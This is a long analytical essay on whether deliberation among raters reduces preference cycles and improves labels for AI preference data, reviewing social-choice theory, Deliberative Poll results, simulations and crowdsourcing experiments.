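In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (2012), Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello think meta-agreement may be hard to reach without substantive agreement, which the theory was meant not to require. People justify their preferences to each other in words that carry approval, such as "fair" or "productive", and few will defend an option as the least fair one. If a group agrees that only fairness matters, and agrees which options are fairest, everyone will rank the options identically.

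To have people at both ends of a line, the group must instead agree on two opposed values, such as fairness and productivity, so that each side has a value to appeal to. They must also agree that ranking the options by one value exactly reverses the ranking by the other. Finally, everyone has to mean the same thing by both words and hold the same beliefs about what each option would do, but many political disputes are about those beliefs.

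By comparison, agreement on a ranking can be easy to reach, because people can agree for different reasons. Ottonelli and Porello give the example of gender quotas, which various feminists and liberals have supported in the name of equality while meaning different things by it. Two raters might both put the balanced answer first, one because it is honest and the other because it is kind, without judging the answers on a shared dimension.

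They also deny that meta-agreement respects pluralism. It allows people to want different things but requires them all to describe the choice in the same terms. It also turns values that merely differ into opposite ends of a scale, so anyone whose ranking doesn't fit the scale looks irrational.

These criticisms challenge List's explanation more than Black's theorem. The theorem requires only that rankings fit a line, for whatever reason, and Ottonelli and Porello accept that discussion might produce such rankings in other ways. Cycles also become rare when most, but not all, raters' rankings fit the line. But the criticisms still have some force for preference data, where raters can use a word like "helpful" in several senses without noticing. A developer could skip the hardest step by writing one dimension into the instructions, but the shared line would then be the developer's choice rather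 than the raters'.

### Can a reasonable rater put the middle answer last?

The last step of the hypothesis is that people who agree on a dimension and on where the options lie along it must, if they are rational, rank the options by distance from their favourite. Roy and Abou Zeid (2023), in *Meta-agreement and Rational Single-Peaked Preferences*, doubt this. They imagine friends choosing between a Japanese restaurant, a Bavarian one and one that mixes the two. Everyone agrees that the question is how exotic the food should be, and that the mixed restaurant lies in the middle. One friend would enjoy either cuisine but dislikes the combination, and so ranks the middle option last without being inconsistent.

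One reply is that this friend is really using another dimension, such as how unusual the combination is. Ottonelli and Porello give this reply to a similar example, in which someone likes very long and very short hair but nothing in between. Roy and Abou Zeid respond that agreeing on a dimension settles which reasons count, but not how to weigh them together. The friend can accept that only the exotic and the conventional matter and still prefer either one alone to both together.

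The reply also leaves the third step unable to predict anything. If ranking the middle option last always proves that someone never shared the dimension, no ranking could show that the step is wrong. Among the nine raters in the example, the three who held cab might understand everyone else perfectly and still think a half-blunt answer is worse than either a frank or a careful one. If they keep that view, the cycle remains, and a developer would have no grounds for treating their rankings as mistakes.

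### Simulated groups that create cycles

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, ran computer simulations in which people adjust their rankings in response to each other. A later paper that reuses the model, *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation* by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, describes how it works. Each participant starts with a random ranking of three options, with ties allowed, which makes 13 possible rankings. Participants take turns announcing their rankings. After each announcement, every listener moves to the ranking that best balances closeness to their own view against closeness to the speaker's. In the 2021 version, listeners always gave their own view at least half the weight.

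Discussion tended to make the group's rankings more coherent, but when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, it tended to create incoherent group preferences. Both results held whether or not participants reached meta-agreement.

In a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, Sahrani (2025) repeated the simulations with 51 voters, three options and no ties. When voters gave their own view a weight below 0.73, no cycles remained after discussion. At weights between about 0.73 and 0.85, groups that began without a cycle could end up with one under one of the three ways of measuring the distance between rankings.

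The Kemeny-Snell distance in effect counts the pairs of options that two rankings order differently. A listener chooses the ranking that minimises the sum of two terms, the squared distance from their original ranking times the weight on their own view, and the squared distance from the speaker's ranking times the remaining weight. Suppose there are three options, the weight on their own view is 0.8, and the speaker's ranking is the exact reverse of theirs, so all three pairs differ. Keeping their ranking gives a sum of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, while switching one pair gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, so the listener switches one pair. If only two pairs differ, keeping their ranking gives 0.8 and switching one pair gives 1.0, so the listener doesn't move. Listeners with this weight therefore change their ranking only when the speaker's is the exact reverse.

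If someone announces abc, everyone who holds cba moves one step, to bca or cab. If someone announces bca next, those who hold acb move to abc or cab, and if cab follows, those who hold bac move to abc or bca. Only abc, bca and cab are left, which are the three rankings in Condorcet's example. Together, the listeners' small, sensible concessions have removed the rankings that were preventing a cycle, so the majority's preferences now form one unless more than half the group holds the same ranking.

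Sahrani also proves that a speaker in this model can gain by exaggerating. Suppose the listeners hold bac and weigh the speaker's view equally with their own. A stubborn speaker who really holds abc can announce acb, and the listeners will move halfway towards that, to abc. But when rankings are single-peaked and the vote selects the median favourite, nobody gains by lying. Discussion before the vote may therefore bring back strategic behaviour that the vote alone would discourage.

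It is uncertain how far these results apply to real raters. The simulated participants announce rankings and never give reasons, so the model is closer to conformity than to deliberation. This weakens the favourable results as much as the unfavourable ones, because cycles that disappear when people drift towards each other's rankings haven't disappeared through understanding. Rafiee Rad and colleagues also found that the first speaker had an outsized influence on the result. Still, the simulations show that participants' willingness to change their rankings could account for a fall in cycles, even without a shared dimension.

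### Why ties change the result

Black's guarantee weakens once raters can record "no preference". For example, five raters might compare answers a, b and c, which lie in that order on a line. Two prefer a to b and b to c, one prefers b to c and c to a, and two put c first and think a and b equally bad. Nobody ranks b below both of the others, so the group seems to pass the test for three answers. Yet its votes form a cycle, because a beats b by two to one, b beats c by three to two, and c beats a by three to two.

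Yet a beats b by two to one, with two raters indifferent, b beats c by three to two, and c beats a by three to two, so the group's preferences form a cycle again. The cycle arises because the two indifferent raters' liking stops falling as they move away from their favourite, c. They like b no better than a, even though b is closer to c.

A stricter condition restores the guarantee. Rankings are single-plateaued if several neighbouring options can tie for favourite, but each step away from those favourites, on either side, leads to an option the person likes strictly less. Rafiee Rad and Roy argue that this condition is the one that matters once people can express indifference, and that the case for meta-agreement doesn't carry over to it. One possible reason is that a rater can accept that the balanced answer lies between the other two and still find the two less blunt answers equally useless.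 In Rafiee Rad and Roy's simulations, discussion still tended to bring groups closer to single-plateaued rankings, provided that participants weren't too attached to their own views.

A developer who adds a "no preference" button gets more honest answers from raters, but checking for cycles becomes slightly more complicated. If the developer treats ties as harmless when calculating S, a group whose majority preferences form a cycle could get a perfect score.

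### Adding beliefs about the options

The 2021 model can't represent a shared dimension, so Sahrani built another to try to include one. Each simulated voter has a level of support for various policies and beliefs about how much each candidate supports them. Voters rank candidates by how closely they believe the candidates' positions match their own. In each round of discussion, voters replace both their opinions and their beliefs with a weighted average of the whole group's, giving more weight to people they trust more. If one voter puts a candidate's support for a policy at 0.5, another puts it at 1, and the first gives 70 percent of the weight to the second's estimate and 30 percent to their own, the first voter's new estimate is 0.85.

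Sahrani's simulations started from the opinions of 247 participants in America in One Room, a large deliberative event for American voters, but the candidates were invented. Cycles became rarer as the simulated discussion went on, and S rose quickly before levelling off.

This is weak support for the hypothesis. Repeated averaging makes everyone in a connected group more alike, so the model almost guarantees a rise in S. The model also predicted participants' final views at the real event less accurately than simply assuming their views hadn't changed, and its simulated voters converged far more than the real ones. Sahrani calls it a "bad approximation" of human deliberation. It leaves out the step that List considered hardest, discovering which dimension matters, because the policies that voters discuss are fixed in advance.

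### When there are two dimensions

Even a perfect discussion may leave raters with more than one dimension. List acknowledged that some problems are so "inherently multidimensional" that people may not even agree on how to look at them. Cycles can return even when everyone agrees on the same two dimensions and on where each answer lies on them.

Suppose raters agree on how to score answers out of ten for helpfulness, meaning how much practical detail an answer gives, and harmlessness, meaning how much it warns and holds back. Answer x scores 2 for detail and 2 for caution, y scores 8 and 2, and z scores 5 and 8. Too much detail can overwhelm a reader and too much caution can sound preachy, so each rater has an ideal amount of both and ranks the answers by their distance from that ideal. The table gives the squared distance from each rater's ideal to each answer.

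| Rater | Ideal detail | Ideal caution | To x | To y | To z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 37 | xyz |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 29 | 5 | 20 | yzx |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 32 | 5 | zxy |

Majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, even though these raters have no misunderstanding left to clear up. Elkind and colleagues confirm more generally that ranking options by distance in two or more dimensions doesn't rule out cycles.

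Two dimensions do not always produce cycles, though. Suppose every rater wants as much helpfulness and harmlessness as possible, ranks answers by a weighted sum of the two scores, and differs from the others only in the weights. The raters then form a line from those who care only about helpfulness to those who care only about harmlessness, and the ranking of any two answers switches at most once along it. Elkind and colleagues call such preferences single-crossing. With an odd number of raters, the majority's ranking is the same as the middle rater's, so there is no cycle.

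With a third quality, cycles can occur even when raters agree on the order for each quality. Suppose everyone agrees that the order is xzy for helpfulness, yxz for harmlessness and zyx for honesty. If three raters each care about a different quality, their group preferences will form a cycle.

A developer could avoid the cycle by asking about each dimension separately. In the example with ideal amounts, the median ideal amount is 4 for both detail and caution, and x is the closest answer. But two of the three raters prefer z to x. Separate questions produce a definite result only because the developer chose how to combine the dimensions, and that choice overrides the majority who prefer z.

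## What happened to people's rankings in Deliberative Polls?

Across nine Deliberative Polls, the share of participants whose rankings fit one common line (S) rose by 0.10 on average, while agreement on the best option fell slightly. These results, which List and colleagues published in 2013, are still the main field evidence that discussion can give a group's preferences more structure without making people agree. They are weaker evidence about cycles, because every group already had a Condorcet winner before it deliberated. The published counts suggest that some of the rise came from people who had no clear ranking at the start.

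### How a Deliberative Poll works

A Deliberative Poll is meant to show what the public would think about an issue if people knew more and had time to talk it over. The organisers interview a random sample and invite its members to spend a weekend together. Beforehand, participants receive briefing materials that set out the arguments for and against each option. During the weekend they alternate between randomly assigned small groups and plenary sessions, where they put their group's questions to panels of competing experts or policymakers. At the end they answer the same questions as in the first interview.

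Trained moderators try to make sure everyone speaks and nobody dominates. They don't steer the group towards or away from consensus, so these discussions are close to what raters would do under a deliberative protocol.

### Thirteen sets of rankings

List and colleagues used nine polls in which participants ranked three or more options, with 13 sets of rankings to compare. Texas electricity companies commissioned six of the polls to ask how they should meet future demand, and three of those also asked people to rank broader goals, such as low cost and a clean environment. The other polls dealt with Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, the future of the British monarchy, and two local issues in New Haven, Connecticut.

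The table groups the issues by how much public attention they had already received. The last column gives the change in agreement, where agreement is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen participants have the same first choice.

| Issue (poll) | Prior attention | Options | S before | S after | Change in S | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policy (SWEPCO) | Low | 4 | 0.405 | 0.556 | +0.151 | −0.150 |
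| Electricity policy (CPL) | Low | 4 | 0.389 | 0.519 | +0.130 | −0.158 |
| Electricity policy (WTU) | Low | 4 | 0.374 | 0.496 | +0.122 | −0.267 |
| Electricity policy (Entergy) | Low | 4 | 0.640 | 0.691 | +0.051 | −0.031 |
| Electricity policy (HL&P) | Low | 4 | 0.521 | 0.677 | +0.156 | −0.025 |
| Electricity policy (SPS) | Low | 4 | 0.559 | 0.649 | +0.090 | +0.013 |
| Revenue sharing (New Haven) | Low | 4 | 0.515 | 0.803 | +0.288 | −0.010 |
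| Electricity goals (SWEPCO) | Moderate | 5 | 0.237 | 0.362 | +0.125 | +0.044 |
| Electricity goals (CPL) | Moderate | 4 | 0.444 | 0.579 | +0.135 | −0.019 |
| Electricity goals (WTU) | Moderate | 5 | 0.243 | 0.330 | +0.087 | −0.040 |
| Airport (New Haven) | High | 3 | 0.773 | 0.811 | +0.038 | −0.052 |
| Head of state (Australia) | High | 3 | 0.828 | 0.776 | −0.052 | +0.090 |
| Monarchy (Britain) | High | 3 | 0.651 | 0.647 | −0.004 | +0.005 |

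S rose by 0.101 on average, and the rise was statistically significant in nine of the 13 cases by a rough but cautious test. Agreement fell by 0.046 on average and rose in only four cases, so people weren't simply converging on the same favourite.

The average rise was 0.141 for issues that had received little attention, 0.116 for those that had received moderate attention and −0.006 for the three prominent ones. List and colleagues had predicted this order, reasoning that people have already discussed prominent issues with friends and family, so a weekend of deliberation should add less structure to their rankings. But the difference between low and moderate attention comes almost entirely from one issue, New Haven revenue sharing. The other six low-attention issues average 0.117, almost the same as the moderate ones.

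The contrast with the three prominent issues is clearer but harder to interpret, because these were also the only issues with three options. With three options, S has a higher floor and less room to rise. The researchers therefore rescaled S so that 0 was the floor and 1 a perfect fit. The average changes became 0.212, 0.149 and −0.014, so the higher floor doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

The researchers had no direct measure of attention and sorted the issues by judgement, but data on participants' initial knowledge support the same conclusion. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010) reports that S tended to rise more on issues participants initially knew less about (a correlation of −0.59).

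### Revenue sharing in New Haven

The largest rise came when residents of New Haven and the surrounding towns considered whether the towns should share property-tax revenue from new businesses. Participants ranked four options: full local control, voluntary agreements between towns, state incentives to share, and a state requirement to share. These have an obvious order from no sharing to compulsory sharing. Someone who ranks local control first and a state requirement second doesn't fit this order, because that ranking skips the two milder forms of sharing in between.

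Before the event, 68 of the 132 participants (0.515) had rankings that fit this line. Afterwards, 106 did (0.803). The number whose first choice was local control fell from 43 to 23, while the number who put voluntary agreements first rose from 14 to 51. First choices for state incentives fell from 48 to 44, and those for a state requirement fell from 15 to 12. The Condorcet winner changed from state incentives to voluntary agreements.

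Agreement barely changed, falling from 0.318 to 0.308. People were about as divided as before over which option was best, but far more of them ranked the options in a way that fit a common scale. List's theory predicts this result. The options' obvious order probably helped, and List and colleagues suggest that discussion made that order easier to see.

### An experiment on the order of topics

A change between the first interview and the last questionnaire could come from the briefing materials, conversations at home or the news. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues varied the order of the two New Haven topics, the airport and revenue sharing, to isolate the effect of the weekend's sessions. They randomly assigned eight small groups (64 people) to discuss the airport first and eight others (68 people) to discuss revenue sharing first. Everyone answered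 the questionnaire before the event, after the first session and at the end of the weekend.

The measurement after the first session is the most informative because by then everyone had received the same materials and spent a session deliberating, but only half had deliberated about revenue sharing.

| S for revenue sharing | Before the event | After the first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
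| Revenue sharing first | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Airport first | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

S rose by 0.31 among those who had just discussed revenue sharing and by 0.07 among those who had discussed the airport. It then rose another 0.21 among the airport-first participants after they discussed revenue sharing, and stayed about level among the others. In each half, the Condorcet winner switched to voluntary agreements during the period when that half discussed revenue sharing.

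This is good evidence that the sessions caused much of the rise, but the numbers are small and the two halves happened to start 0.09 apart. After the first session, the gap between them was 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.08. Farrar and colleagues estimated their margins of error by resampling individuals, but people in the same small group influence each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

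The experiment also can't separate the effect of talking from that of listening to experts, because every session combined a small-group discussion with a panel. On two factual questions about revenue sharing, the share of correct answers rose by 40 percentage points among those who discussed it first and by 6 points among the rest. Nobody received the same information and then thought about it alone, so the facts might have produced much of the change in rankings without any exchange of reasons. Farrar and colleagues also mention that having to agree on questions for the panel might have pushed people in each small group towards a common way of framing the issue.

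For the airport, the order of topics made little difference. By the end of the first session, S rose from 0.80 to 0.81 among those who had discussed the airport and from 0.82 to 0.88 among those who hadn't. The researchers think people had already formed their views, since the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year but mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

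### When the shared line changes

S can fall even while people move towards a new common line. Participants in the Australian poll ranked three options: a directly elected president, a president appointed by parliament, and keeping the Queen. The line that fit the most people had the directly elected president in the middle before the event and the appointed president in the middle afterwards.

In a 2006 draft of their paper, List and colleagues report that, among the less informed half of participants, the share who fit the later line rose from 0.363 to 0.682. But 0.860 had fit the earlier line, so S, which counts only the best line at each point, fell from 0.860 to 0.682. The weekend may have weakened an old way of seeing the choice without fully replacing it. Anyone who measures S among raters should therefore also record which line fits best and track how many people fit each line over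 time.

The Australian poll also offers a partial check on whether the event caused the changes. Among participants, the Condorcet winner changed from the directly elected president to the appointed one. Researchers later interviewed 227 people who had taken part in the first survey but not the weekend, and a separate national survey covered 3,439 people after the referendum. In both groups, the directly elected president still won and the best line had not changed. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because people chose whether to attend. Apart from this and the New Haven experiment, the evidence on S consists of before-and-after comparisons with no control group.

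### Learning or copying?

List and colleagues tested whether participants had simply copied the rankings of politicians they liked. In the ten of 13 cases where it was possible, they divided participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. S rose by 0.147 on average among the better informed and by 0.052 among the rest, and the better informed had the larger rise in all ten cases.

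Much of that gap comes from the three prominent issues, where S rose by 0.081 among the better informed and fell by 0.106 among the others. On the seven more obscure issues, S rose by 0.175 among the better informed and by 0.120 among the others. Since S rose considerably even among people who learned less about these issues, some of the rise could come from copying.

The comparison also isn't an experiment, because the researchers didn't decide who would end up well informed. People who absorb facts quickly may also see sooner how a set of options fits together, whether or not they discuss them. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examine a related risk, that members of small groups become more alike or follow whoever dominates.

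### People who began without a first choice

The published counts suggest another explanation for part of the rise. In the SWEPCO poll on electricity policy, only 149 of the 232 participants had a recorded first choice before the event, compared with 224 afterwards. In the CPL and WTU polls on the same subject, about a third of participants had no first choice at the start, and there was a similar jump. List and colleagues calculated S as a share of all participants, so if people without a ranking count as not fitting the line, S can rise simply because more people have formed one.

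The paper doesn't report how many people without a first choice counted as fitting the line. If none did, the share of SWEPCO participants with a first choice who fit the line fell from 0.63 to 0.58. On the same assumption, the share also fell slightly in the CPL and WTU polls, and the average rise across all 13 cases was about 0.05 instead of 0.101. The share still rose a lot for revenue sharing, from 0.57 to 0.82. If some people without a first choice did fit the line, the rise among those with one was larger than calculated here.

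The same three polls account for almost all of the fall in agreement, which averaged 0.19 in those three and less than 0.01 in the other ten cases. The agreement measure leaves out anyone without a first choice, so some of the drop may come from people who had just formed a view and whose views were more varied. It seems safer to conclude that agreement stayed about the same.

The rise may still have value. Ghafouri and colleagues suggested that half-formed preferences might become definite during deliberation, and the Texas polls may show that happening. But List's theory is about people organising preferences they already have, which is different from forming a preference for the first time. A developer could tell the two apart by letting raters record "no preference" before and after they talk.

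### No top-level cycles to remove

The study shows groups moving towards a condition that prevents cycles. But all 13 groups had a Condorcet winner both before and after they deliberated, so the study can't show whether deliberation removes an existing cycle at the top of a group's preferences.

Even when there is a Condorcet winner, the options below it can form a cycle if there are at least three of them. This was possible in ten cases, which had four or five options, but the paper doesn't report whether it happened in any of them. Such cycles matter more for preference data than for these polls, because a reward model has to score every answer, while political scientists mostly care about the winner.

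The lack of cycles at the top isn't very surprising. The 2006 draft cites calculations that even very large groups whose members rank the options at random would lack a Condorcet winner only 8.8 percent of the time with three options and 25 percent with five. In the WTU poll on goals, only a third of participants fit the best line even after the event, yet the group had a Condorcet winner both before and after it.

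Deliberation changed which option won in eight of the 13 cases. This may matter more to a developer than any effect on cycles, because a model trained on judgements made after deliberation could learn to favour a different answer. A higher S doesn't show that the new winner is better.

The polls also say nothing about transitivity within a person, because participants ranked the options instead of comparing them in pairs.

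### Later studies

Nobody seems to have repeated the before-and-after test of S in a real discussion since then. The most obvious opportunity was America in One Room, a 2019 event that brought 523 American voters together for a weekend and surveyed a control group of 844. As Sahrani points out, though, it didn't collect full rankings of the options. Participants rated each policy proposal from 0 to 10, which shows how far opinions moved but not whether people saw the options as arranged along the same line.

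At the event, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most sharply. Ten months later, participants' policy views had moved back considerably, and their overall change since the start was no longer clearly different from the control group's. They had spent those months in a bitter election campaign, which raters of chatbot answers would not usually face. Still, the judgement someone gives on the last day of a discussion may differ from the one they would give a year later.

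Related research measures whether people's rankings fit their reasons. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) asked participants in 19 deliberative forums how much they agreed with statements about an issue, then had them rank a few policy options. In one forum, the issue was a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. The statements covered the road's effects on coral reefs, tourism and access to remote areas, and the options ranged from paving it with bitumen to closing it.

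For every pair of participants, the researchers calculated how closely their views on the statements matched and how closely their rankings matched. Their Deliberative Reason Index is high when pairs with more similar views also have more similar rankings. The index rose in the vast majority of forums. It rose most where the organisers had first spent time on group building, which establishes norms for the discussion. *Deliberative Reason and the Effect of Minipublic Configurations*, a follow-up with 22 cases, notes that group building and voting procedures were hard to separate in the earlier data, so the size of the group-building effect is uncertain.

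This index may suit preference data better than S in one respect, because it doesn't require everyone to use a single line. But a high score doesn't rule out cycles. In Condorcet's example with three people and three options, every pair of rankings has a correlation of −0.5. If every pair's views on the statements also have a correlation of −0.5, each pair agrees about the options exactly as much as about the statements, but the majority's preferences still form a cycle.

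Laboratory experiments on committee voting don't settle the question either. In one common design, the experimenter assigns each member's preferences and then observes whether majority decisions keep shifting. Discussion can't change what the members want, so the design can't test List's hypothesis. Experiments could also compare how often individuals and groups that must decide together contradict themselves. But a group may choose consistently by following its most confident member. For preference data, it would be more useful to know whether each person's choices become more consistent after discussion.

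### From public policy to chatbot answers

In some ways, raters resemble participants in the polls where S rose most. They are unlikely to have talked with friends about which of several explanations of a tax form is best, just as few people in New Haven had talked about revenue sharing. But when the prompt is about abortion or immigration, the disagreement may be as familiar as the one over the British monarchy, where S didn't rise.

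Most preference data, however, come from comparing two answers at a time. As Grossi notes, any set of rankings of two options is single-peaked, so S would always be 1. To repeat the test, a developer would need raters to judge at least three answers to the same prompt, and enough raters to distinguish a change in S from chance. The polls had 132 to 343 participants per issue, whereas preference datasets often have fewer than five raters per prompt.

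Chatbot answers may also be harder to arrange along a single line than the revenue-sharing options, which differed mainly in how much compulsion they involved. Two chatbot answers can differ in length, tone, accuracy and caution at once. The Texas results are somewhat encouraging, since S rose even though the goals of low cost, a clean environment and new jobs have no natural order. But after the event, only 33 to 58 percent of participants fit the best line.

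The biggest practical difference is that a Deliberative Poll devotes hours of discussion and expert testimony to one or two issues, while a rater may judge dozens of unrelated prompts in a day. This would matter less if a shared line carried over from one subject to the next, but the New Haven experiment gives little sign that it does. Among people who had received briefing materials on both issues but had so far discussed only the airport, S for revenue sharing rose by just 0.07, within the margin of error.

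Raters might benefit more from discussing criteria that apply to many prompts, such as how much caution a medical answer needs, than from discussing individual answers. The polls didn't test this. A developer could test it with the New Haven design by having half the raters discuss criteria for medical answers first while the other half discuss criteria for legal ones. Both halves would then judge answers to new prompts of both kinds before switching topics. Each half would serve as the other's control group, and every rater would still discuss both topics.

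## Do annotators who discuss give better labels than annotators who work alone?

On questions with a checkable answer, annotators usually get more right after they discuss, but the gains range from under 2 percentage points to more than 30. Some of the gain probably comes from thinking again or writing down a reason, which annotators can do alone. Questions of taste or value have no answer key, so researchers have often measured agreement instead. Agreement tends to rise after discussion, but it looks much weaker when the labels are compared with those of someone who wasn't in the discussion.

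These experiments resemble preference labelling more than Deliberative Polls do, because paid strangers spend minutes on short texts. But most of the experiments used factual questions, and none had people choose between two chatbot answers.

### Written arguments between strangers

Later work still borrows designs and data from the experiments of 2016 to 2019. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. The official guidelines contain rules that few people would guess. For example, anyone who has held national office in a country counts as having lived there, so a sentence about "Bush and his secretary of state" shows that Bush lived in the United States.

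The researchers chose 20 sentences that earlier annotators had found hard. Most workers were wrong on many of them, and in those cases hiring more independent workers only makes a wrong majority more likely. Majority-vote accuracy stayed at about 58 percent.

In the MicroTalk system, workers who never met answered a question, wrote a justification, read an earlier worker's argument for the opposite answer, and could then change their own answer. The 116 people who completed all these steps were right 71 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for 51 people who only answered. But more than half of that gain came before the 116 read anyone else's argument, when they were already right 66 percent of the time, perhaps because writing a justification made them check the rules. Drapeau and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the extra work had driven away less careful workers.

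Bad arguments also persuaded people. In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer as corrected a wrong one. In a later comparison, readers changed their answer 20 percent of the time after reading a worker's argument and 46 percent of the time after reading one written by the researchers, but the share of changes that led to the right answer was about the same. Better writing seems to have made people more willing to change their answers but no better at judging when to.

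In the best-known result, the full system reached 84 percent accuracy, compared with 58 percent for majority vote and 64 percent for a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable workers, all for the same money. That version kept only workers who wrote complex justifications. Without this filter, the system did only about as well as independent labelling at 30 cents a question, which would pay for six independent workers. According to the paper, all 20 sentences were also true examples of someone having lived somewhere, so better judgement and a greater willingness to answer "yes" would have produced the same score.

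In 2017, Chang and colleagues introduced Revolt, a system that used workers' explanations of disputed items to produce richer guidelines. They found that people often disagreed because the categories were incomplete or ambiguous. For preference data, richer guidelines may be more useful than changing individual workers' minds.

### Live discussion

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) put 316 workers into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The groups discussed the disputed items by text chat in two rounds an hour apart. Each person then gave a final label, or chose "irresolvable" instead, without seeing the others' answers. Nobody had to agree, though there was a 50-cent bonus for each case in which the whole group chose the correct answer.

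The groups worked on two tasks. One used sentences like those in MicroTalk. In the other, groups judged whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, and sarcasm has no official definition. Groups were less likely to reach the same label when members thought that a case was subjective, that the definition was fuzzy or that the evidence was contradictory. After adjustment for these factors, however, groups agreed on sarcasm cases at least as readily as on factual ones. A group's agreement was therefore poor evidence that a case had a right answer.

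Groups were also more likely to agree when some members wrote much more than others, perhaps because one person's explanation convinced the others, or because the others gave up. In either case, a deliberative protocol that balances speaking time could look worse than an unbalanced one if a developer judged it only by agreement.

The study had two small comparison groups. In one, 26 people saw who disagreed with them but couldn't discuss it. In the other, 24 people labelled the items again. Such groups are the right way to separate the effect of discussion from that of a second look, and Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that the verbal exchange was important for accuracy. But groups this small can reveal only large differences, and the overall gain was slight. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis, reports that accuracy on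 sentences with a known answer rose from 47.2 to 48.9 percent across 1,003 labels. Some of those labels were for items that nobody discussed, which makes any effect of discussion look smaller.

The study's distinction between kinds of disagreement is useful in practice. Judgment Sieve, a workflow that Chen and Zhang published in 2023, separates ambiguity in an item from disagreement between people. An item can be ambiguous because it lacks context, and discussion won't supply the missing context.

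*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) reported much larger gains. It paired workers who had given different answers, let them argue in a live chat, and then matched them with others who disagreed. On the "lived in" task, individual accuracy rose by 16.7 points, compared with 6.8 points when workers read a single written counterargument, as in MicroTalk. In a version of Codenames, a word-association game with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 percent.

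Live chat has an obvious advantage because a partner can respond to a person's specific mistake. But Chen and colleagues also taught workers how to argue, and rewrote the guidelines as five short rules that were easy to cite. In pilot tests, arguments that cited the guidelines were the most convincing. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from workers helping each other apply the rules. Two people comparing a chatbot's poems have no such rules, so the gain may not carry over to them.

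Chen and colleagues also tried MicroTalk's filter for complex writing, and it didn't improve the quality of their workers. The 84 percent figure may therefore depend on a filter that doesn't work elsewhere.

### When a group can check the answer

Discussion should help most when people can recognise a right answer once someone explains it. *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2023) collected 500 group chats about a logic puzzle of this kind. Participants saw four cards, each showing a letter or a number, and chose which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is the vowel and the odd number, because a vowel on the back of the odd number would break the rule. People often choose the even number instead of the odd one.

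The share of correct answers to the puzzle rose from 11 percent before the discussion to 33 percent afterwards. In 43.8 percent of the groups that finished with a correct answer, nobody had started with one, so those groups weren't just copying a member who already knew. However, no comparison group tried the puzzle twice without discussing it.

Chess puzzles also have a best answer, but it is harder for a group to verify. In *DELICHESS* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026), 107 groups each discussed three puzzles with five possible moves each. A chess program ranked the moves, and players scored 1 for choosing the best move, 1/2 for the second best, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The average score rose from 0.473 before discussion to 0.552 afterwards. Scores improved in 157 of the 321 discussions, stayed the same in 50 and fell in 114.

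In 52 discussions, the best move started as a minority choice and became the most common one. In another 60, at least one player started with the best move, but the group's most common final answer was something else.

In these results, growing agreement was almost no guide to whether a group's answers had improved. Among discussions where the most popular answer gained a larger share of the group, scores rose in 143 and fell in 102, so 58 percent of those whose scores changed got better. The figure for all 321 discussions is also 58 percent.

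### An AI system that asks the questions

Khadar and colleagues replaced the discussion partners with an AI system so that annotators wouldn't have to wait for each other. Each of the 133 participants labelled one review for sarcasm and one sentence for whether it expressed a relation such as "lived in" or "died in". They then chatted with the system about both items, sending at least two replies on each, and could change their labels afterwards.

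The system ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The researchers instructed it to question people in the style of Socrates, asking for evidence, probing gaps in their reasoning and inviting them to revise claims that didn't hold up. They also told it not to use outside knowledge or push a view. It sometimes asked what would change a person's mind, which can reveal the feature a label depends on. One participant called a review sarcastic because of its title, "Love at First Sip? Not". When the system asked about a plainer title, the participant said the review would then not seem sarcastic at all.

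In the new study, accuracy on relation sentences with a known answer rose from 53.5 to 64.8 percent, compared with a rise from 47.2 to 48.9 percent in the 2018 study. The new result is based on only 71 labels, a count we inferred from the paper's percentages.

| Correct answer | Labels | Right before the chat | Right after the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence expresses the relation | 26 | 18 | 17 |
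| The sentence does not express it | 45 | 20 | 29 |
| All sentences | 71 | 38 | 46 |

The net gain was eight correct labels, all from sentences where the right answer was "no". Answering "no" every time would have got 45 right, one fewer than the participants got after their chats. The researchers also report that the system occasionally misled people by telling them that a sentence must state the relation outright, when an implied one would count. That error pushes people towards "no", so some of the improvement may reflect a stricter standard applied to sentences where "no" was usually right.

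The comparison with 2018 is also weak. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to talk to the system or to each other. The 2018 participants came from a different website seven years earlier, started with lower accuracy and hadn't discussed every item. The new study also didn't include people who reconsidered alone or wrote a justification, the step that may account for more than half of the gain in MicroTalk. The study shows that people's answers improved after talking to the system, but not that the system helped more than human partners would have.

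People changed their sarcasm labels 6.2 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the 11.4 percent in the 2018 study. There were no correct answers to compare against, so we can't tell whether the changes improved the labels.

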